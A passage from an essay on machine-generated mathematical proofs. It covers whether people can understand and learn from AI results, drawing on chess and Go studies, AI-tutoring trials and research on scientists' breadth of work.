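Earlier searches for simpler explanations have had mixed results. Gamburd quotes Wolfgang Haken telling a congress in 1978 that the computer could print the full four-colour proof, "perhaps on 30,000 pages; but who wanted to see it?" In 1997 Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas published a simpler proof that reduced the nearly two thousand arrangements of countries to 633 and used a more efficient method to check them. A computer still did the checking. After two decades people had a much tidier proof of the same kind, but not the explanation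 Thurston wanted.

The classification of finite simple groups is an even longer case. Daniel Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon began rewriting its proof in the 1980s, hoping to fit it into about 5,000 pages. The first volume came out in 1994, two years after Gorenstein died, and the tenth in 2023. The new proof is shorter and more orderly, but few people will ever read all of it.

Part of the reason may be that the answer is complicated. There are several infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional groups that fit into none of them, and any proof has to account for those exceptions. But the four-colour theorem has no exceptions and its proof still needs hundreds of cases, so a simple statement doesn't guarantee a simple proof.

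It may or may not be possible to shorten the Riemann proof into an explanation people can follow. The proof uses long chains of theta lifts, and people might be able to describe a chain by explaining a typical link, which makes it more promising than a proof with hundreds of unrelated cases. But explaining even one link may require several large theories that people would have to learn first.

### Shorter and clearer

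Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, approaches the problem from computer science. Letovsky's 1980s doctoral thesis, on what it means to understand a program, included software that found familiar patterns in a program and replaced each with a reference to a named routine. A programmer who reads "sort the list" doesn't have to work through the twenty lines that do the sorting. Letovsky suggests measuring how comprehensible a proof is by its length, not counting the shared library of definitions and theorems it draws on. Proofs also get shorter when someone notices a recurring pattern and names it. An AI system that never introduces such names will write longer, less comprehensible proofs.

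The theorem about sums of two squares supports this. The proof using norms takes one line for a reader who knows that the norm of a product is the product of the norms, but other readers will find it quicker to multiply out. So the length of a proof depends on what the reader already knows. The atlas's three-step summary of the Riemann proof is likewise short only for someone who knows a lot of number theory.

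Letovsky accepts that criteria besides size may matter, and surely some do. A compressed computer file, for example, is very short but unreadable. If an AI system shortened a proof by naming thousands of patterns that occur nowhere else, a reader would have to learn all those names for just one theorem. Patterns that appear in many proofs are more worth learning.

Farmer (2026) writes in *An Alternative Approach to Formal Mathematics that Focuses on Communication and Accessibility* that formal proofs can certify a theorem very reliably but "often do a poor job of communicating why" it is true. Farmer would keep the precise formal language for definitions and theorems but not require a machine to check every proof, so that people could write proofs for one another in the ordinary way.

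In the formal language, one can then show that two facts have the same cause. Zero is the only number you can add to any number without changing it, and 1 is the only number you can multiply any number by without changing it. Instead of proving these facts separately, one can prove that an operation never has two such elements. If e and f were both such elements, combining them would give e, because f changes nothing, and also f, because e changes nothing, so they are equal. Farmer's method carries this theorem over to addition, multiplication and any other suitable operation.

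Farmer estimated in July that at most 1% of the people who use mathematics worked with proof assistants such as Lean, partly because these tools take so much effort to learn. AI systems have since taken over much of that effort. This makes certificates easier to produce, but it doesn't make the proofs easier to communicate to people.

### Who will write the explanations?

So far experts have written most of the good explanations of machine proofs, often with some help from AI. Tao, for instance, used a chatbot to discuss the Jacobian example and confirm several calculations. If AI systems could write good explanations themselves, far more proofs would have them.

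The best evidence on this comes from *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), in which about 30 expert referees graded 39 solutions from four AI systems in early June. Seventeen passed, but a pass reveals little about the writing, because the editors had told the referees to give any comprehensible and correct solution at least "minor revisions", however bad the exposition. The referees' comments are more informative than the grades.

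The solutions support Tao's complaint that AI systems dwell on trivialities and hurry past what matters. One justified a trivial step with "because (d-1)-b=d-b-1". Another was correct and followed the same general strategy as the human proof, but "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out". None of the solutions to a problem about Möbius bands included a diagram, though readers in that field need them. One exception was a solution in computability theory, which the referees judged to be perhaps slightly better written than a typical human one, although it failed to cite work that it may have drawn on.

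A proof without an explanation can miss a stronger result, as one problem in probability shows. The problem was to determine when a weighted sum of random yes-or-no outcomes is at least as large as its average with a certain probability. The human authors' main insight was that this question is connected to a well-known conjecture about sums of numbers. The best AI solution contained correct and new results, and its central tool was an instance of the same conjecture in a slightly different form, but the system didn't identify it as one. If it had, it could have used an existing theorem to settle the question for all sufficiently small probabilities, as the human authors did.

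The systems have improved since June. Experts graded the third batch in October, and First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) reports separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution. The strongest system, ProofCouncil, solved nine of the ten problems, and GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven for a total of $36. Citations were much better than before, according to the group's press release, First Proof (2026), though only four of Astra's ten solutions cited earlier work adequately. Exposition was still "generally weak", and a third of ProofCouncil's answers averaged a negative score for it. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, warns against pooling the two rounds' results because both the problems and the scoring changed.

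Someone also has to judge the explanations. First Proof's referees met for two days in June and used about 60 days of expert time in total to grade 39 solutions of at most 12 pages each. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, called the work "kind of a painful, thankless task" in an interview for *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026). AI systems will probably write better explanations before long. Lean may help with their structure, because it can confirm that the steps of a summary lead to the theorem, as it did for the Riemann atlas. But Lean can't check whether a reader has understood the summary. To test that, a person has to read it and try the idea on a problem the author didn't mention.

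## Whether people learn from machine results or only rely on them

Researchers have tested what people learn from machines, first with board game players and more recently with students. Machines have been better than every human at chess since the late 1990s and at Go since about 2016, so players have had longer than mathematicians to learn from them.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

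AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched inside the program for ideas that human players lack, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

AlphaZero's neural network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a set of weights on those numbers, so that a position gets a high score when the concept is present. To find the weights, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with worse lines that it had also explored. They looked for weights that favour the chosen line after every move t, and kept as many of the weights as possible at zero:

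v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t)

Here v is the list of weights, z⁺(t) describes the position after t moves of the chosen line, and z⁻(t) does the same for a worse line. Suppose the network described each position with only three numbers, and the chosen line led to (9, 2, 5) while the worse one led to (3, 2, 6). The weights (1, 0, 0) give scores of 9 and 3, so the first number may represent something that AlphaZero's plan was meant to increase.

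The search concentrated on positions where two versions of AlphaZero of slightly different strength disagreed about the best move, because an idea that appears so late in training is likely to be advanced. It still produced many familiar or useless candidates, so Schut and colleagues checked whether each concept could be taught to an early version of AlphaZero that seldom found the right moves for it. They trained this version on some examples of the concept and tested it on others. For comparison, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then discarded 27.1% of the remainder because patterns from human games could account for them about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games.

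Each grandmaster tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody named or explained the concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying AlphaZero's play | Solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

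Together, the four grandmasters improved from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to solving 24 of 51. They did better on eight of the thirteen concepts, the same on three and worse on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept because there were only four players. They acknowledge that the players may just have learned to look for strange moves. Training on random AlphaZero positions provided a comparison that addresses this worry for the machine student, but the paper describes no such comparison for the grandmasters.

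One of the puzzles suggests what they learned. A grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, where a black pawn could attack it by advancing to h6, then retreated it to e3. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king, though the detour seems to waste time. White can later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position, but would be losing if the black pawn were not on h6. Anyone who sees this can explain the plan and say what would make it fail.

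The concept behind the puzzle is harder to define. Another puzzle for the same concept involves a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king, and Schut and colleagues concede that it isn't clear exactly what the two puzzles have in common. So a grandmaster may be able to use an idea that nobody can yet put into words. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a possible reason for this difficulty in a different chess network. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50–65% accuracy in the deeper layers, which produce its strongest play.

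It is also unclear how much AlphaZero has improved top-level chess. Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, said in 2019 that its influence had made him a very different player. But *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024), an analysis of 11.6 million decisions by elite players, found mostly steady improvement over four decades, with no significant effect from the recent neural engines on the best players. Players this good have little room to improve, so a real effect could be hard to detect.

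### What changed in Go

The evidence from Go is stronger. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a superhuman program, to estimate how much each move reduced the player's chance of winning compared with the best move the program could find. The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and other superhuman programs followed.

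To test whether the players had only memorised the machines' moves, Shin and colleagues looked for improvement where memory would help little. The human moves that differed from KataGo's choice, about 60% of the total, also improved. By the 21st move, 99% of games had reached a sequence not found earlier in the records, yet moves 21 to 50 improved too. Players also replied better immediately after an opponent had departed from the machine's recommendation.

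Professionals' new moves also improved. Before the superhuman programs, the first move that made a game different from all earlier ones was about 0.61 points worse than other moves on the researchers' quality index, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. After the programs appeared, the gap was only about 0.09 points.

*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* suggests another explanation, that people copy the machines' solutions and pass them on. Human moves have matched the programs' moves much more often since 2017. Copying probably accounts for some of the improvement, especially in the opening, but it can't easily explain better moves in positions nobody had seen before.

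Go players did not learn much just by watching AI play. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) found that professionals kept their old strategies when they could study only AlphaGo's moves. They improved once they could run a comparable program themselves. Bilalić and colleagues describe a natural experiment in South Korea, where Go players doing military service had no access to the new software. Those players did not improve significantly, while players with access did.

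A player with the software can try a different move and see how the program would respond and how the chance of winning changes. The Lean code for the Riemann hypothesis is more like the record of AlphaGo's games, which lists every move without commentary. Number theorists will probably learn more from it by asking an AI system what happens if they change a lemma than by reading the files in order.

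Even with this help, people have not caught up. They can learn a great deal from a machine and still understand only part of what makes it strong. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* notes that no human player has had an Elo rating above 3,900, whereas AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. By the standard Elo formula, a human rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against it.

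### Why mathematics may be harder

Go players get feedback in seconds, as a single number. Lean can check whether a step in a proof is valid just as quickly, but it doesn't measure whether mathematicians understand the purpose of the step. They can therefore misunderstand an argument for a long time without noticing, especially if they never have to use it.

Games also offer plenty of practice, because AlphaZero can supply any number of positions that call for the same idea. The Riemann hypothesis is a single problem. Readers will meet theta lifts many times in its proof, but a new definition that appears only once will be harder to learn.

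A chess player can also succeed by finding the right move without being able to explain why it is right. Mathematicians have to explain their ideas to one another, so learning as the grandmasters did, without putting it into words, would not be enough. The grandmasters also already knew the pieces and the rules, while someone reading a machine proof may first have to learn several unfamiliar theories.

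In one respect, learning from machine results is easier in mathematics than in chess, because a formal proof gives a reason for every step, while AlphaZero's moves come without reasons. Mathematicians can start from the reasons in a proof and look for the idea that organises them.

### Better practice, same exam

Most people who learn mathematics from AI will do so by talking to a language model, and trials of this kind of learning have had conflicting results. The best-known took place in a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. According to PsyPost, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms spent four 90-minute sessions on mathematics. One group practised with textbooks and notes. A second also had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third had GPT Tutor, a version with safeguards to protect learning.

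During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than those without AI, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. All of them then took an exam without AI. The GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the students who had never had a chatbot. The GPT Tutor group scored about the same as those students, even though it had scored more than twice as high in practice. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, conclude that students had used the unrestricted chatbot as a "crutch".

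A trial at Harvard seems to point the other way. *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2024) compared an AI tutor with a class in which physics students worked on problems together and got feedback from experienced teachers. Over two weeks, the 194 students took one lesson of each kind, on surface tension and fluid flow. They learned significantly more with the tutor, and in less time.

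The students in the Turkish trial were practising, while those in the Harvard trial were learning a topic for the first time. The Harvard tutor also followed a lesson that physicists had planned, with the same activities and feedback notes as the class. KQED reports that its instructions were to encourage students to try a problem before it revealed the answer. But GPT Tutor also had safeguards and produced no gain in the exam, so careful design doesn't guarantee one. Neither trial shows how much students would remember a year later.

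In a shorter-term study of memory, half of 120 university students were allowed to use ChatGPT for an assignment about AI. According to ScienceAlert, they averaged 5.75 out of 10 on a surprise test 45 days later, while the students who had worked without it averaged 6.85.

A trial with chess clubs is especially informative because the two groups differed only in whether they could ask for more help. Glessmer (2026) writes in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* that 216 club members trained at home for 12 weeks. Poulidis explains in *Research platform overview* that the training app alerted everyone to critical positions but let only one group ask it for the best move. According to Knowledge at Wharton, players who could ask improved by 30%, less than half the 64% improvement of those who couldn't.

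People left to themselves often ask an AI for the answer. In a set of experiments that theslowai summarises, 61% of the participants with an AI assistant said they had used it to get direct answers, 27% said they had asked for hints or clarifications, and 12% said they hadn't used it. All three groups had done equally well beforehand, so the people who asked for answers hadn't started out weaker. People who lost the assistant after ten or fifteen minutes then skipped more problems than those who had never had it.

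Making help slightly expensive might reduce this temptation. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment in which 75 people practised logic puzzles. People without AI increased their speed by 1.95 correct answers a minute, those who paid a high price for each AI request by 1.66, and those who paid a low price by 1.32. The trend is as expected, but the difference between the no-AI and low-price groups could easily be due to chance.

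Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found a similar pattern among programmers in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). Participants learned an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant understood the library less well on average, but some ways of using it, such as asking for explanations, preserved learning.

### A trial with students of proof

Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?*, studied students learning to write proofs in a course at Carnegie Mellon University. They randomly assigned 75 students to get early access to two AI tools and another 78 to wait until after the next exam. One tool was a chatbot that would discuss any mathematical question. The other commented only on proofs that students had already written.

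Students with early access to the AI tools scored 2.56 points higher on their homework. In the exam, which they took without AI, they scored 2.47 points lower after the researchers adjusted for scores on an earlier exam. The 95% confidence interval runs from 5.60 points lower to 0.66 points higher. The tools may therefore not have harmed exam scores, but they are unlikely to have helped them much.

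Once everyone had access, students who sent the chatbot more messages did worse in the following exam, by about three points for every hundred messages. This held after Chen and colleagues adjusted for earlier exam results and students' initial confidence. Use of the feedback tool was not linked to lower scores. However, students chose how much to use each tool, so the heaviest chatbot users may have been struggling in ways that the earlier exam didn't show. Chen and colleagues recommend against using an open-ended chatbot as a tutor, which is sensible but goes somewhat beyond this evidence.

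*Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (2026) evidently describes the same course, so it doesn't provide a second, independent trial.

The tools ran on models from 2024, which made mistakes that current ones would probably avoid. One student tried to count the five-card hands that contain exactly two jacks. The student chose two of the four jacks, then three different ranks for the other cards, and finally a suit for each of those cards:

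6 × 220 × 64 = 84,480

The other three cards can in fact be any three of the 48 that are not jacks, so the right answer is:

6 × 17,296 = 103,776

The student's method leaves out the 19,296 hands in which some of those three cards share a rank. But the chatbot suggested that the method counted some hands more than once, which sent the student looking for the wrong mistake. A better model would help with this problem, but it would not necessarily help a student who types "Tell me the answer", as one did, and a more reliable answer might even be more tempting.

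Professional mathematicians know how to work through a proof and have more reason to do it, so they may learn more from AI than these students did. Nobody seems to have run a comparable trial with them. Mathematicians also have no human expert to ask about some machine proofs, whereas students can usually find a proof in a textbook or ask a lecturer.

### Illusions of understanding

People may not notice that they have failed to learn. In a 2024 *Nature* article, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett distinguish three illusions of understanding in science. Scientists who use AI may overestimate how deeply they understand something. They may think they are considering every possible hypothesis when they are considering only those that AI can help them test. They may also regard an AI system as having no point of view, although it reflects the data and choices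 that went into it.

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated the first of these, the illusion of explanatory depth, in 2002 by asking people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. People rated their understanding quite highly, then lowered their ratings after trying to write out how the device worked. Moradifam (2026), in *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI*, thinks students are prone to the same illusion when an AI system writes a fluent solution for them. A mathematician who has followed a clear summary of a machine proof could easily make the same mistake.

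Messeri and Crockett made their argument without running an experiment, and the later trials support it only in part. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the chess players who could ask for the best move were under no illusion about their habits. They knew they were relying on this help too much, and they still used it more and more. In Chen and colleagues' course, the students who used the chatbot most tended to be less confident. But the researchers measured confidence before the students got access, so the trial can't show whether the chatbot made anyone overconfident.

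Using the AI tools made one student from the course more confident of having solved a particular problem correctly, but "not entirely" more confident about new ones, the student said in an interview. This reasonably describes the difference between knowing that an answer is right and understanding it.

The two dangers need different remedies. Someone under an illusion needs a test to reveal it, but the chess players needed something to stop them from asking the machine too early.

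### What separates learning from reliance

In the more successful arrangements, people tried a problem before seeing the answer. The Harvard tutor encouraged this, and the feedback tool at Carnegie Mellon required it. Teachers had found the approach useful before chatbots existed. *DIY productive failure* reports that trying first improved performance in a large undergraduate biology course, even compared with well-developed active teaching. An attempt gives people something to compare with the answer. For example, someone who has spent an hour trying to rule out a case will notice the line of the proof that rules it out.

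Explaining the argument afterwards also helps. Chen and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Mark Hodds, Lara Alcock and Matthew Inglis, in which students understood a proof better when they had been trained to explain it to themselves as they read. Reading an AI system's explanation probably teaches less, because it takes much less work.

Finally, people have to work without help for a while to find out whether they have learned anything. In Turkey and at Carnegie Mellon, performance with AI was a very poor guide to learning, and there is no reason to think that researchers can judge their own understanding by how smoothly a chatbot conversation goes.

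The mathematician Najib Idrissi, who uses AI a great deal in research, has a similar standard. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026) is happy for an AI system to suggest the key idea of a proof, but thinks that authors must understand what they use and be able to explain it. Like Tao, Idrissi distrusts polish, and watches for faults such as an extra assumption that slips in unnoticed or a theorem applied where it doesn't hold. A Lean check rules these out in the code, but not in the written explanation that most people will read.

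### Checking one's own grasp of a machine proof

A reader can try all this with Tao's explanation of the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which is based on multiplying a linear factor by a quadratic one. Before reading it, they could spend half an hour looking for a polynomial map that is invertible near every point but not as a whole. Almost everyone will fail, but they will learn which requirement is hard to meet.

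After reading it, they should put it away and answer some questions on paper. For example, why must the two factors not share a root? Suppose the linear factor is x − 1 and the quadratic is (x − 1)(x − 2). Now move one of the two equal roots very slightly, to 1.01. Two pairs of factors give the resulting cubic:

(x − 1) and (x − 1.01)(x − 2)

(x − 1.01) and (x − 1)(x − 2)

Both pairs are very close to the original pair, so multiplication can't be reversed even near it, and the example would fail the conjecture's test. A reader who can work this out understands what the condition is for, rather than only remembering that Tao imposed it.

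The next question should be one that the explanation doesn't answer, such as what happens when both factors are quadratic and their product has degree four. If the product has four different roots, there are six ways to choose which two belong to the first factor, so six pairs give the same product (ignoring constant multiples). To get another counterexample, someone would still have to show that the allowed pairs of quadratics form a set equivalent to ordinary space, which was the difficult part of the original example. A reader who already claims a new counterexample has followed the algebra but missed the main obstacle.

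AI can help with this exercise if readers try to answer the questions first. Moradifam suggests that AI systems might one day conduct oral examinations, asking follow-up questions to find misconceptions. A reader can already ask a chatbot to write questions about a proof and withhold the answers until the reader has written their own. The chatbot can then criticise those answers, as the feedback tool at Carnegie Mellon does. Idrissi gives promising arguments to two or three other models and asks them to find mistakes, but doesn't treat their agreement as confirmation, because models tend to make the same errors. Trying the questions again a month or two later is also worthwhile, since people can forget an argument they once understood.

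Few if any people could now pass such a test on the whole Riemann proof, but a number theorist can take it one part at a time. They might be able to explain from memory why a limit on the running totals over the primes rules out zeros off the critical line, but not why the theta lifts produce that limit. In that case they understand the end of the proof, rely on Lean for the middle, and know which part to study next.

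## Whether AI has widened or narrowed what individual researchers do

Few researchers take a test like this when they move into a new field, so studies of breadth mostly look at what people publish. "Broader" can mean three things. A biologist who starts publishing in engineering has a broader output. A field becomes broader if its members together study a wider range of topics. A person's understanding becomes broader if they can explain and apply the results of more fields. If a hundred biologists each used AI to write a paper on the same engineering problem, each would have a broader output, but as a group they might cover fewer topics, and none of them would need to understand any engineering.

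Hoel's argument that AI will bring back polymaths depends on broader understanding. Nearly all the data are about output or topics.

### More papers, closer together

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. *Nature* later accepted the study.

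To find papers that used AI, the researchers trained a language model on titles and abstracts, starting with papers from eight well-known AI journals and conferences. They used the model to identify other journals that mostly publish AI work, then retrained it on papers from those journals. Experts labelled 1,320 papers as a check, and the model scored 0.875 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of flagged papers that really used AI with the share of AI papers it found. It wrongly flagged a geoscience paper containing the words "representing" and "deep", where "deep" described uncertainty rather than neural networks.

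The model flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total. Most of the period predates chatbots, so these are largely papers that used machine learning to analyse data. A chemist who learned some biology from ChatGPT and didn't mention it in the abstract would count as not using AI.

Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations and led their first project 1.37 years earlier. The gains in papers and citations held among scientists with similar early careers, though Hao and colleagues accept that they can't fully establish the cause. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of American research grants, found much smaller gains in publications. It found no gain for projects at the National Science Foundation, and the gain at the National Institutes of Health was concentrated in papers that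 were not hits. Publishing more papers also doesn't necessarily mean working outside one's specialty.

To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues had another model turn each paper into a list of 768 numbers, so that papers on similar subjects lie close together. They took 1,000 papers at a time, found the average position c, and measured the distance from there to the farthest paper:

knowledge extent = the largest value of ‖pᵢ − c‖

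Here pᵢ is the position of paper i. They repeated this for 1,000 random samples of AI papers and 1,000 of other papers in each discipline. The AI papers typically covered 4.63% less ground and clustered in areas with plenty of data. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite one another.

Hao and colleagues conclude that AI shrinks the range of topics scientists study, but their comparison doesn't quite show this. If topics lay along a line, three AI papers might sit at 4, 5 and 6, and three others at 1, 5 and 9. Both groups are centred on 5, but their extents, measured as the greatest distance from the centre, are 1 and 4. The extent of all six together is still 4. Science as a whole narrows only if people who take up AI abandon outlying topics they would otherwise have studied.

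Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, looked at whole disciplines instead. Using 2.5 million full texts, they compared the words and technical terms in pairs of papers from each year between 2015 and 2025. In physics and mathematics, the average difference between papers hardly changed. Computer scientists' papers became more alike, but that trend began long before ChatGPT and has slowed slightly since 2021. Papers in the health and life sciences seemed to converge faster after 2022, but most of the apparent narrowing disappeared when Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 stock phrases about matters such as licensing and authors' roles.

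An average over pairs could miss the loss of a few unusual topics, while the knowledge extent of a sample depends entirely on its most unusual paper. Still, three years after ChatGPT's release, there was no clear sign that it had narrowed whole disciplines.

AI can even draw people towards neglected topics. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found that after the release of AlphaFold2, basic research grew more on proteins whose structures had been unknown than on those whose structures were already known. This fits Hao and colleagues' explanation, since scientists had avoided these proteins partly because they lacked data, and AlphaFold2 supplied some of it.

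The effect might be different if AI also chose the questions. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) had AI agents generate 219,655 research ideas. The ideas were more concentrated than human papers in the same areas, and they stayed much closer to the agents' starting papers than later human work did. Newer agents may do better, but a scientist who took topics from these agents would probably have explored less.

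### More fields, fewer tasks

The best evidence on individual output comes from Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*. They followed 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedicine, and sorted their papers into 26 fields. The average scientist published in 2.3 fields in 2022 and 2.8 in 2025, 15.6% above the earlier trend. The share who published in a field new to them rose from 30.4% to 35.5%.

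Zheng and colleagues don't claim that AI caused this. They couldn't observe who used AI, so they estimated it from writing style. Authors whose recent papers read most like AI-assisted text already had broader work before ChatGPT, and the gap then widened. Established scientists moved farther from their earlier work than before, while junior scientists hardly changed. If AI helped, it may mostly have helped researchers whose work was already broad, or whose jobs were secure enough to let them take a risk.

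Individual papers that use AI also tend to draw on more unusual combinations of knowledge. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports that they were 16.1 percentage points more likely than other papers to rank in the top tenth of their field and year for such combinations, but only slightly more likely to introduce new terms and concepts. However, a paper can combine two fields without any of its authors understanding both.

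Publication records link every author to the paper's field, whatever each one contributed. Zheng and colleagues therefore also examined 137,120 papers that state who did what, using 14 standard roles such as writing software or supervising. The average number of roles reported per author fell from 4.78 in 2022 to 4.56 in 2025, and co-authors had fewer roles in common. Bianchini and Coroama (2026), in *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*, found the same narrowing in 117,211 papers from the journal PLOS ONE, mainly in teams whose members had never worked together before. The two studies are not fully independent, because about 94% of the papers in Zheng and colleagues' analysis of roles also came from PLOS journals.

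So scientists now publish in more fields but do fewer of the jobs on each paper, which continues the specialisation that Jones found among inventors. Someone who writes the software for papers on cancer, soil and sleep has a broad publication record, but may understand little of any of these subjects beyond the data.

One finding is more encouraging for Hoel. For researchers with the most AI-like writing, the breadth of their papers depended less on the breadth of their collaborators. Zheng and colleagues suggest that these researchers can increasingly combine fields without relying as heavily on collaborators from those fields. Their publication records can't show whether they learned the other field or AI supplied what they needed from it.

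### Breadth for a day at Procter & Gamble

An experiment can at least show whether AI broadens people's output. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 791 staff at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble to develop a product idea for a problem from their own business unit, with or without a tool based on GPT-4. Some worked alone, and others in pairs of one technical and one commercial specialist. Judges who didn't know who had used AI rated each proposal for quality and for how technical it was.

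When people worked alone without AI, technical staff leaned towards technical proposals and commercial staff towards commercial ones. With AI, this difference disappeared. AI also improved the quality of a lone worker's output by 0.37 standard deviations, while adding a human partner instead improved it by 0.24. One person with AI therefore did about as well as a pair without it.

This is good evidence that AI broadened the proposals, but many participants took more than three-quarters of their final text from the AI. If the same system writes most of two proposals, they will probably resemble each other whoever submits them. Dell'Acqua and colleagues point out that someone who keeps the AI's sentences may still have guided the AI and checked its work carefully.

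Another result suggests that AI users understood their own ideas less well. Everyone first produced five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, compared with roughly 37% for people with AI and 20% for a random choice. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that people may absorb an idea less deeply when AI helps them develop it, though flattery from the AI could also explain the result. AI users still ended up with better ideas, because the ideas they chose from were good enough to make up for choosing less well.

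The experiment lasted a day, and nobody tested the participants later without AI. Dell'Acqua and colleagues leave open whether this kind of work leads to "genuine knowledge growth" or only gives people temporary access to expertise.

Boston Consulting Group tested this in 2024 in an experiment with several hundred of its consultants. With ChatGPT, consultants who weren't data scientists came close to data scientists' standard on a coding task. But on a test of coding knowledge afterwards, they did no better than colleagues who hadn't done the task. This agrees with the results of the Turkish school trial.

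Even with AI, people working outside their own field may not match specialists. *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* (Rand, 2026) describes a study of 78 workers at IG Group, a derivatives trader. AI helped marketing specialists and software developers attempt work outside their usual roles but did not make them experts in it.

Existing expertise may also explain some of the gains. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) argues that AI mostly benefits people who developed their judgement before AI existed. The Procter & Gamble staff had worked at the company for more than ten years on average, so they already knew much about the products and probably about one another's jobs. Someone who had used AI since their first week at work might get less from it.

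### The cost of changing fields

Researchers who change fields usually pay for it in influence. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, measured this cost in millions of papers and patents. For papers, they compared the journals that a new paper cites with those the researcher had cited over the previous few years. If a and b are the two lists of citation counts, the size of the move, or pivot, is:

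pivot = 1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Suppose a researcher has cited one immunology journal 40 times and one chemistry journal 30 times. A new paper that cites them in the same proportions has a pivot of 0. One that cites only the chemistry journal has a pivot of 0.4, and one that cites neither has a pivot of 1.

The farther researchers moved, the less often their papers ranked among the top 5% by citations for their field and year. In 2020, about 7.4% of papers with the smallest pivots ranked that high, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest. Hill and colleagues found this penalty across fields and career stages. It has grown over five decades, as one would expect if newcomers have more and more to learn. Citations measure how other researchers receive a paper, so a low count doesn't prove that the newcomer misunderstood the field.

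If ignorance causes most of the penalty, AI should reduce it, but there is no good evidence yet that it has. Zheng and colleagues measured pivots in a similar way, using fields instead of journals, and found that the average rose slightly, from 0.226 in 2022 to 0.242 in 2025. They say it is too early to know how this affects the quality or impact of the work. Later data could also be misleading, because if AI leads people to make moves they would never have risked before, the average result of changing fields might get worse even though AI helps everyone who does it.

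Part of the penalty has little to do with knowledge. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds that applicants to doctoral programmes already face a penalty in admissions for changing discipline. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline seems to remove about three-quarters of it, and AI can't provide that recommendation even if it helps an applicant learn the subject. Admitted students who had changed discipline were less likely to graduate than other students and no more likely to have exceptional success in research, so the admissions committees' caution may not have been mere prejudice.

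### Solving a problem without knowing what it is

Some amateurs have used AI to solve research problems without doctoral training. Liam Price was 23 and had no advanced training in mathematics when he used GPT-5.4 Pro to solve an Erdős problem this spring, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*.

Erdős gave a score to every set of whole numbers in which no number divides another. The score is the sum of 1/(n ln n) over each number n in the set, where ln is the natural logarithm. The primes score about 1.64, and in 2022 the mathematician Jared Duker Lichtman proved that no other such set scores higher. Erdős also guessed that the highest possible score falls towards 1 as the smallest number in the set gets larger. Lichtman had tried to prove this too, but got stuck.

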